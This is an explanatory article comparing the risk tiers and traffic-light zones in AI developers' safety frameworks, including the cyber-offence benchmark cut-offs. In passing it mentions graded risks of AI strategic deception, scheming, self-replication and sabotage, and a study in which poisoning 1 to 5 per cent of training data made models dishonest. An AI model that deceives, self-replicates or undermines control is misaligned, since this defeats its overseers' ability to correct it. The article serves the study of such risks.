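# Traffic-light risk grades in AI safety frameworks, and whether flagged models and techniques are permitted anyway

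## What is a risk grade, and what is it supposed to do?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are rules for handling models that could help someone cause a catastrophe. A framework lists the dangers the company tests for, the levels of danger it recognises and what the company will do at each level. These levels are risk grades. They form a small ordered set of colours, numbers or words, such as green, yellow and red zones or tiers with names like High and Critical. The developer assigns a grade to a model, to a single capability of a model or, less often, to a technique for training models. The grade is supposed to determine what the developer does next, whether that is routine handling, extra protection or a halt.

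The schemes date from September 2023, when METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* under its earlier name, ARC Evals. METR proposed that a developer state what level of capability its current protections can handle, and when it would have to stop until those protections improved. Anthropic published the first company policy that month. OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic, a developer of coding models, in July 2024 (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, 2024).

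Governments then helped the practice spread. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), promising to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. METR counted twelve companies with a published policy in March 2025, and the same number in the December edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had none in December, according to the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

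METR warned in 2023 that voluntary commitments alone would not contain the risk, and lawmakers have since begun to call for safety frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

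### The five parts of a graded scheme

Alaga and colleagues find four components in a typical framework: identifying risks, assessing them, mitigating them and governing the process. A slightly different division is more useful for following one model through the rules. A graded scheme needs something to grade, evidence about it, a threshold, a required response and a person who decides. METR's original example of a language model that might guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps for making a biological weapon can illustrate all five.

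A developer can grade either the bare model or the finished product with its filters and monitoring, and the two grades may be very different. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, so its grade reflects what an attacker could extract after getting past the refusals. One release criterion at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is that the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model with dangerous knowledge would pass that test if it reliably refused. In the example, the developer grades the bare model's ability in biology.

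For evidence, developers rely mainly on evaluations, which are tests for particular dangerous capabilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen it could automate, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Suppose the developer in the example runs similar trials, and novices with the model produce far better plans than novices with only a search engine.

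A capability threshold is a defined level of ability that triggers specified safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at the point where a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The model in the example has crossed this threshold.

A risk threshold instead limits the probability and size of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A comparable threshold for the biology model would limit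 how much its release may raise the chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle but capability thresholds more practical. Society cares about harm, and a model's abilities are only a proxy for it, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, what resources they have and how well society can defend itself. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and abilities are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses for its daily decisions.

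**The required response.** A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. METR named two for the biology model. The developer must use training, monitoring or restrictions on use to make it impossible for users to get help with weapons, and it must protect the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as far as possible and stop building models with such capabilities until it can.

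Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. As an invented example, suppose that a model without safeguards would raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by 1 in 1,000, and that the developer's risk threshold is 1 in 10,000. The risk before safeguards is then ten times the threshold. If the safeguards defeat 95 per cent of attempts, the residual risk falls to 1 in 20,000 and the model can be released. If they defeat only 80 per cent, the residual risk is 1 in 5,000, which is still too high for release. The model's biological capabilities are the same in both cases, so its capability grade is too. Few developers could calculate this with real figures, and in practice someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

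Developers word the response to a grade differently. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) distinguish tripwire thresholds, which lead to outcomes such as "do not release", from ladder thresholds, where each level calls for stronger protections. They put Meta in the tripwire group and Anthropic and OpenAI in the ladder group. The contrast is less sharp in practice, because Meta's 2025 framework also requires staff to bring a High-risk model down to moderate risk, which lifts the bar on release.

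After a model is tested, a person or committee at the company decides whether to withhold it. Under the OpenAI framework in force in 2025, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks". At Naver, the South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee decides. In the example, somebody inside the company reads the trial results and the report on the safeguards, and signs off on the decision.

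### Why developers fix thresholds in advance

Karnofsky (2024) describes the logic of these schemes as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place and will delay deployment if necessary. The developer commits to this before anyone knows whether a model will have that capability.

The main reason to set risk limits in advance is that a company has, as Koessler and colleagues point out, strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. By the time a model is ready, the company has paid for the training and customers may be waiting, so almost any residual risk can come to look tolerable. A limit the company wrote down earlier, when nothing was yet at stake, is harder to argue away. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, makes a milder version of the point in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*,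 warning that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become "more ad hoc".

Developers also have a practical reason to identify the protections they need well before launch, because protections against weapons misuse or serious cyberattacks can take a long time and a lot of money to build. METR expected a written policy to help a company decide which tests and protections to work on first.

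The third reason is political. METR argued that people who think AI is extremely dangerous and people who think it is too early to worry can both accept a conditional rule, because development halts if the tests find dangerous capabilities and continues if they do not. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) likewise presents the approach as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

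All this depends on the tests. METR conceded from the start that the science was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a lower risk estimate instead of changing the limit. The company can still rewrite the limit, too. The Seoul commitments allow a signatory to change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

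A threshold set in advance leaves a record, so outsiders can check a company's eventual decision against its earlier promise. They could not do this if the company had chosen its standard only when it made the decision. But the threshold does not bind a company that controls both the test and the text of the framework.

### Four things that can happen to a flagged item

A flagged item is a model, capability or technique whose grade requires more than routine handling under the rules. The biology model is one, and four things can now happen to it.

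| Outcome | What the developer does with the biology model | Does it count against the scheme? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Withholds it, withdraws it or stops training it | No |
| Conditional permission | Releases it with the required safeguards in place | No, so long as the safeguards work |
| Regrading | Moves it to a lower grade without adding safeguards | Yes, unless better evidence justifies the move |
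| Waiver or rule change | Releases it without a required safeguard, or drops the requirement first | Yes |

When a developer refuses a flagged model or technique, or permits it with conditions, it is doing what it decided in advance. Regrading changes the finding, and a waiver changes or suspends the rule. Both reopen the earlier decision when the company has most to gain from a favourable answer, so only these two can count against a scheme.

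Under most frameworks, a red or High label means conditional permission, though people often read it as a ban. The release of a model with a dangerous grade therefore doesn't by itself show that the developer broke its framework. The Seoul signatories agreed to identify risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", to proceed only where residual risk stays below the threshold, and to abandon a model only in the extreme case. In METR's December 2025 count, all twelve policies describe safeguards for deployment, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Conditional permission is preferred because METR expected the capabilities that help with bioweapons to arrive together with very beneficial ones, such as in medical research, and a flat ban would lose those benefits too.

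However, conditional permission limits risk only if the required safeguards work. According to Ziosi and colleagues, standard risk management requires the developer to reassess the risk once the safeguards are in place and, if it is still too high, to add more, halt the deployment or recall the model. A developer that installs a filter and never checks whether it works has formally met the condition but doesn't know whether the risk has fallen.

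In a regrading, the assessment changes while the model and its protections stay the same. This is easy to confuse with conditional permission, where the grade can also change. Under Microsoft's framework, for example, a model can start at high risk and end at medium once the company has applied its safeguards. That is conditional permission, because the company acted to reduce the danger. Regrading can be proper too. A larger trial might show that novices gain nothing from the biology model after all, and a good scheme must be able to correct a false alarm. Meta's framework provides for this. When a model appears to make a catastrophic scenario possible, the company pauses development and checks whether other barriers would still prevent the outcome. If they would, it updates its scenarios and assesses the model again. A regrading is suspicious when the grade falls shortly before a launch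 and the developer publishes no new evidence to explain it.

A developer can be open about waiving its own safety limit. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a developer might in some scenarios continue past its limit if it thought its rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other ways to prevent it. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking this exception and that its work was no longer safe. Disclosure makes the developer accountable for using the exception, but it doesn't replace the missing safeguard.

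Rule changes are harder to interpret, because frameworks are supposed to improve with experience. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. The number of versions alone doesn't show whether the policy became stricter or looser. A revision counts against the scheme when it allows an item that would have failed under the earlier version.

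Loose drafting can make it hard to tell a waiver from conditional permission. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends a level of security for models that reach its thresholds, but also lets the company judge a lower level adequate, for example if other models of similar capability are protected at that level. Releasing a model with the lower level is conditional permission under this framework, but would need a waiver under a stricter rule.

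## How are green, yellow and red zones drawn?

Most developers name their grades with words or numbers, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, use traffic-light colours. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, separately for each type of risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025) applied version 1.0 to 18 models from seven developers.

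### The AI-45° Law

The colours go back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the same laboratory. Yang and colleagues picture a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. If both improve at the same rate, development follows a line at 45 degrees. The "law" is the principle that developers should stay close to this line, with some room for deviation. Yang and colleagues argue that actual development has fallen well below it, because AI's capabilities have grown much faster than the means of making it safe.

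The red lines lie in the lower right of the graph, where a system is very capable and not very safe. Yang and colleagues base them on five dangers from the International Dialogues on AI Safety: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with developing weapons, cyberattacks and deception. The yellow line is an early warning that a system may be about to reach the red region. Systems below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those beyond it need more rigorous assurance.

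A 45-degree line has a definite meaning only if capability and safety share a unit, and neither has an agreed unit. A developer therefore can't use the law to work out where the limits lie for a particular model. The law's main contribution to the framework is the idea of two limits, one for outcomes that nobody should accept and an earlier one that leaves time to act.

### From a threat scenario to a coloured zone

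To place the lines, the framework's authors first work out how harm could come about. They look at three things, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define in a companion document by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which the model operates, including its users, the systems it connects to, the regulations that apply and the oversight available.
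- The threat source is whatever could set off the harm. For misuse this is a malicious outsider, according to the project's web page, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. For loss of control it is the model's own tendency to undermine control, and for accidents it is a mistake by the operator or the model.
- The enabling capability is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen when no extra safeguards are in place.

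Assessors focus mainly on bottleneck capabilities, which largely determine whether the harm can happen. In biology, for example, Shanghai AI Laboratory tests whether models can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, because practical execution is often the main obstacle to building a weapon.

The red line is an unacceptable outcome, and the yellow line is a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to it. For cyber offence, the red line is an AI system that can cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks. A model approaches the red line if it makes human attackers much more effective or can carry out attacks by itself, so the laboratory sets a yellow line for each.

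A model's zone determines how its developer should handle it. The developer can deploy a green model routinely, with continuous monitoring. It can still deploy a yellow model, but in a controlled way and with stronger safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, these include identity checks on users, restrictions on what users can send to the model and receive from it, and oversight of where it is in use. If a model is red, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk sufficiently.

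### A worked example: cyber offence

The 2025 report goes furthest towards a numerical rule in its chapter on cyber offence, which has one test for each yellow line.

To test whether a model could help a human attacker, Shanghai AI Laboratory used CyBench, a set of 40 professional-level "capture the flag" challenges in which a contestant breaks into a system or cracks a code to find a hidden string of text. The scenario is an attacker with some knowledge who uses a model to exploit known weaknesses faster. Each model worked in a sealed-off computer environment with standard hacking tools and internet access. The laboratory gave it a bare description of each task without hints and ran each challenge once, with a limit of 30 messages and three submitted answers.

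The safety score is one minus the share of challenges solved. The laboratory set the yellow line at 0.6, and a model that scores below this triggers the warning. A model would have to solve at least 17 of the 40 challenges to enter the yellow zone. The best performer, DeepSeek-R1, solved 10.

In the autonomous attack scenario, an AI agent breaks into a target with hardly any human guidance. The laboratory built a new test for this, PACEbench, with 15 tasks in four groups. Nine tasks each involve a single known vulnerability and together make up 30 per cent of the score. In three, the model must find the weak machines in a network (20 per cent). One is a full attack chain, where breaking into one machine opens the way to the next (20 per cent). In the last two, the model must get past a firewall (30 per cent). A model passed a task if it succeeded within five attempts. The yellow line is a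 safety score of 0.5, so a model crosses it by earning more than half of the available points.

| Model | CyBench result | Safety score (yellow below 0.6) | PACEbench result | Safety score (yellow below 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5% | 0.78 | 41.7% | 0.58 |
| o4-mini | 22.5% | 0.78 | 38.3% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0% | 0.80 | 26.7% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 17.5% | 0.83 | 16.7% | 0.83 |
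| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0% | 0.75 | 13.3% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 |

All 18 models stayed on the green side of both lines, but by very different margins. On CyBench, DeepSeek-R1 would have had to solve seven more challenges to turn yellow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much closer to the line on PACEbench. If the tasks within each group carry equal weight, as seems likely from the published scores, it would have turned yellow by solving one more network task and one more single-vulnerability task, or just by getting past the second firewall.

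The tasks were difficult, though, and the models' failures give some support to the green grade. No model completed the full attack chain. A few got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a properly configured one. Models also often failed to exploit a weakness when the laboratory hid it among machines that had none, even if they could exploit it in isolation. Nearly all the CyBench challenges that models solved had taken the fastest human team under 11 minutes, but one had taken 42 minutes and another 132.

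The cut-offs are harder to defend. The laboratory based 0.6 and 0.5 on these same test results, so these thresholds lack the main advantage of ones fixed in advance, which is that the results can't influence them. The laboratory didn't necessarily choose the numbers to keep models green, and it had no obvious reason to, since none of the 18 models was its own. But the chapter gives no reason why a model solving 39 per cent of CyBench is acceptable and one solving 43 per cent is not. The laboratory calls the thresholds a preliminary reference.

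The name "safety score" is also misleading, because the score mainly measures skill at hacking. The laboratory found that more capable models had lower safety scores and concluded that there may be an inherent trade-off between capability and safety. But if safety is measured as the share of hacking challenges a model fails, more capable models will tend to score lower whatever protections surround them. Refusals are a partial exception, because the laboratory used the proprietary models through their developers' ordinary interfaces, and a model that refused a task would have failed it and received a higher safety score.

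In practice, both yellow lines are capability thresholds. The deployment environment and the threat source help determine which test the laboratory runs, but neither affects the score. A model that anyone can download and modify gets the same colour as an equally capable model behind a monitored interface, even though the first is easier to misuse. The colour can also depend on how the tester runs the model. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B solved 5 per cent of the CyBench challenges with step-by-step reasoning off and 17.5 per cent with it on.

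Shanghai AI Laboratory states in its summary that no model crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. It is more cautious in the body of the chapter, where it adds that it is "not able to rule out the possibility" that frontier models have crossed the line, and advises developers to strengthen protections for any model that comes near it. The 40 challenges were run only once each, so a few lucky or unlucky runs could shift a score noticeably.

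Cyber offence has no numerical red line. The laboratory considers existing benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to show whether a model could cause real-world destruction, and recommends more realistic simulations and a judgement by security professionals. Its finding that no model was red in this area is therefore an inference, not the result of testing against a red line. The inference is reasonable, because a model that can't finish a three-step attack in a test environment is unlikely to be able to take down a power grid.

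### What colours did the 18 models get?

| Type of risk | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | None past the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | None past the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
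| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

No model was in the red zone for any risk. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they could change the opinions of people or other models through dialogue. The laboratory assigned no zone for collusion because that risk arises from many agents acting together, and a single model's ability is a poor guide to it.

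The result for biology and chemistry is the least settled. Several models beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On one benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1 per cent against the experts' 38.4 per cent. But finding a planted error in a written protocol is much easier than making a weapon. The laboratory used automated tests instead of trials with human participants, and concluded that it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment before it could say more. For most of these models, then, yellow would be a precaution, because the evidence neither shows nor rules out that they crossed the line.

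The report's summary table gives each test one mark for all the models together, which hides differences between them. For example, self-replication has the highest mark of any test, although most of the models were green for it. A reader who saw only this table could easily think that AI models in general had reached the yellow zone for self-replication, when only a handful of reasoning models had.

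The 18 models were also already publicly available when the laboratory graded them. A yellow grade calls for controlled deployment, but the laboratory did not control how these models were deployed. Thirteen were open-weight, meaning anyone could download them and run them privately, so even their developers could no longer impose identity checks or monitor use. The grades were useful as a survey of the field, but they came too late to inform decisions about whether to release these models.

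The survey is also dated, since the laboratory stopped adding models on 10 July 2025. By then it had already noticed that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling with newer releases. Developers have since given their own models much higher risk grades for cyber, and in September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the top level in its framework. The survey's green result for cyber offence therefore can't be assumed to cover current models.

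### Does the 2026 version still use colours?

In February 2026, the laboratory published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. It updates five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It does not update biology and chemistry, although the first report's findings were least conclusive there.

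The headline results no longer include zones. The 2025 summary table had a risk-zone column, which the new table omits. Orange in the new table only marks new parts. The abstract and introduction describe the results by area without placing any of the 13 models in a green, yellow or red zone. *Safety Report*, the project's web summary of this version, uses a severity scale from Low to Critical and labels results "Pass" or "Monitor". The benchmark figures on that page are marked as illustrative, so they don't show how risky any model is.

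Liu and colleagues put more effort into harder tests and possible remedies. They expanded PACEbench from 15 environments to 32, so a model's score can now change even if its ability hasn't. This makes the new scores difficult to compare with the old cut-off of 0.5. In a new experiment on deception, they found that contaminating only 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training data could make it dishonest across unrelated subjects.

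Their remedies had mixed results. One training method reduced opinion shifts in their persuasion tests by up to 62 per cent without harming the model's general abilities. But safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection against agents that picked up unsafe habits as they extended their own memory and tools. These findings matter because the yellow zone relies on such safeguards.

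The wider project still uses the colours. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have since produced a Framework 2.0, and Tse and colleagues adopt its red and yellow lines in their companion document on open-weight models, which uses all three zones.

### Who uses the zones to decide on a release?

There is little sign that any developer has used these colours to decide whether to release a model. The 2025 report was an outside assessment, and no developer had promised to act on it. None of the twelve companies in METR's list of published safety policies is from mainland China, where the framework's authors are based. Tsinghua University's website lists the 2025 report as adopted by "international AI safety institutions", without naming any.

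The companion framework comes closer to a rule that a developer could apply, because Z.AI, which co-wrote it, releases open-weight models itself. For these models the zones determine how much of the model the public gets:

- In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights in full. The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable even for versions that someone has deliberately modified to remove the safeguards.
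- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release or carries it out in stages. It might give access only to vetted researchers, or offer the model through its own servers while it decides about the weights.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends or postpones the release. If a model turns out to be red after its weights are public, nobody can recall it, and the response has to come from hosting platforms and others who handle the model.

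Tse and colleagues also correct a weakness in the 2025 cyber tests, which treated open and closed models alike. They recommend that developers judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do with further training. An open model should therefore count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of tested ability than a closed one. One reason is that removing the safeguards may take a professional team, but once that team publishes the altered model, ordinary users can download it.

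Tse and colleagues add a fourth factor, societal resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the other three factors exceeds what society can absorb, so the same model might be acceptable in one place or year and unacceptable in another. This makes sense in principle but is hard to apply to open weights, which become available everywhere at once. A developer would have to decide whose resilience counts, and the least prepared country would presumably face the greatest risk. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement on the four factors and set no numerical cut-off, so two careful assessors could easily give the same model different colours.

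The closest example of a real application is the release of GLM-5.3, one of Z.AI's own models. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Under the framework, developers should treat yellow models this way. However, Tse and colleagues present the case as an example of staged release and don't say that the model was graded yellow, so it shows that the yellow response is practicable but not that a colour grade led to it.

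### The same colours for business uses of AI

Companies that use AI rather than build it sometimes sort their uses into red, yellow and green as well. These schemes grade each use mainly by its legal status rather than by the underlying model's ability, so one model could power uses of all three colours. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, a company would put social scoring in red because the law prohibits it, software that ranks job applicants in yellow because the law attaches special duties to it, and a spam filter in green. Red is stricter here than in the Shanghai framework, since a company can't make a prohibited use lawful just by adding safeguards.

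## How do the large developers set their tiers?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each grade their own models. Their lower thresholds look much alike, but the companies differ more in how they handle a model that reaches the top tier.

### The tiers now in force

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), which the company plans to rewrite, has two tiers, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. The tiers cover biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI dropped its earlier Low and Medium tiers because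 they played no practical part in its work.

Anthropic originally sorted models by AI Safety Level, or ASL. Each level was a set of protections, and a model moved up when its abilities crossed a threshold. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, it could deploy a model with ASL-2 protections if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds. A model that had crossed a threshold needed ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic had to check that it didn't need more than that.

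Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, keeps ASL-3 as the name of a set of protections but no longer sorts models by level. It instead has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons (CB-1) and one for novel ones (CB-2). The third concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage, and the fourth automated research.

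The main tier in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) is the Critical Capability Level, at which a model without extra protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets these levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for harm that is significant but not severe. So far the lower tier covers weapons of mass destruction and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), but not cyberattacks. Each critical level also has an alert threshold, meant to warn the company before a model reaches that level.

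Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the successor to a framework from February 2025, has three tiers: Moderate or lower, High and Critical. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that could lead to them, then grades a model by how much it would contribute to any of those scenarios before safeguards are applied.

Because Anthropic has no cyber threshold, chemical and biological weapons are the best subject for comparing all four.

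| Tier | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | High-standard security, and High-standard safeguards against misuse before external release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that would meet a Critical standard |
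| Anthropic: known weapons (CB-1) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons and use them | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections, including filters, access controls and security |
| Anthropic: novel weapons (CB-2) | Can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
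| Google DeepMind: Tracked | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Apply safeguards and find the remaining risk acceptable before external release |
| Google DeepMind: Critical | Helps the same actors enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | As for Tracked, plus a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) and a recommended security level |
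| Meta: High | Release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, such as small groups with little skill succeeding at complex laboratory work | Release only after safeguards reduce the risk to Moderate or lower |
| Meta: Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels; release only as for High |

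The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of the Forum's six members, which also include Amazon and Microsoft. It found that the companies based their lower thresholds on slight variations of the same question, which is whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use biological threats, compared with other available resources.

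The same tier name can mean different levels of risk at different companies, so readers can't compare two companies' models by grade name alone. In May 2025, Microsoft rated a model Critical if it significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon. OpenAI would have rated the same model only High, because it reserved Critical for novel threats or fully automated production.

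The developers' responses differ even more. If a model lets experts develop a novel weapon, OpenAI halts development, whereas Anthropic extends existing protections to more uses. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which developers would make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or steal the model. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard alone.

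### What does OpenAI require at Critical?

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical tier in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-day flaws, which are software flaws the defenders don't yet know about, and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The model must be able to do this for flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical real-world systems. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

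OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards that a Critical model would need. On a literal reading, it could resume development once it had written the standards down, before it had built any safeguards. A separate rule largely prevents this by requiring a Critical model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

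The entry doesn't say whether the halt covers only the model that reached the tier or its successors too. The question wasn't pressing in April 2025, when OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. By October 2026 at least two of its models had reached the tier, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* still took the definition from the April 2025 text.

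The threshold for High is much lower. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI can continue to develop such a model under High-standard security. It must add safeguards against misuse before releasing the model externally, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it internally on a large scale.

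Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the halt. Once a model reaches the cyber threshold, the company must find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model externally, but not before using it internally or developing it further. The company also recommends only moderately strict security for the model's weights. It acknowledges that state-backed attackers might want them, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage, and concludes that tighter security is probably not worth the harm to innovation.

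Like OpenAI, Meta requires protection during development. At the Critical tier, however, it will restrict access to the weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The High tier has no such qualification, so the security guarantee, as written, is weaker for the more dangerous models.

### From a threat scenario to a capability threshold

Developers usually derive a threshold by working forwards from a possible attack. They first choose the harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might contribute, or from what models can do and ask how someone might misuse it. Good threat modelling combines both approaches and draws on outside experts, simulated crises and the history of similar technologies.

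At this step, developers also decide which dangers to grade. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, severe and newly possible because of AI, if tests can measure the capability, and if the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it removed persuasion from its tiers because the risk didn't meet these criteria. Google DeepMind has a critical level for harmful manipulation, though it calls this level exploratory. A highly manipulative model could therefore cross a threshold at Google DeepMind but receive no grade for manipulation at OpenAI.

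The second step is to find what currently stops the attackers. For a biological attack, the Frontier Model Forum lists obstacles that a model might remove: coming up with a workable idea, acquiring materials and equipment, designing and producing the weapon, and releasing it. Suppose a small group can manage the first two, but its experiments keep failing and nobody in it can work out why.

The third step is to describe the ability that would remove the obstacle, which here would be diagnosing failed experiments well enough for a novice to complete the work. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels this way, as the minimum set of capabilities a model needs to cause the harm. The description must be realistic about what advice can achieve, since a novice with an excellent tutor still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum therefore recommends treating the threshold mainly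 as a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

The last step is to place a warning some distance below the dangerous ability. Developers need this margin because tests can miss abilities and because models improve between tests. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

Google DeepMind uses an alert threshold to catch models before they can reach the critical level unnoticed between full assessments. When a model reaches the threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If it concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the alert threshold instead. This is sensible after a false alarm, but it also lets the people who receive a warning change the threshold for the next one.

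Nobody yet knows how large the safety margin should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would flag a model well before it reached the dangerous scale. In October 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Its public history of the policy records that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead (Anthropic, 2026).

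#### Help compared with what?

A threshold for how much a model helps an attacker also needs a baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a hypothetical world without generative AI. Some developers instead measure a new model's marginal risk by comparing it with whatever is already available.

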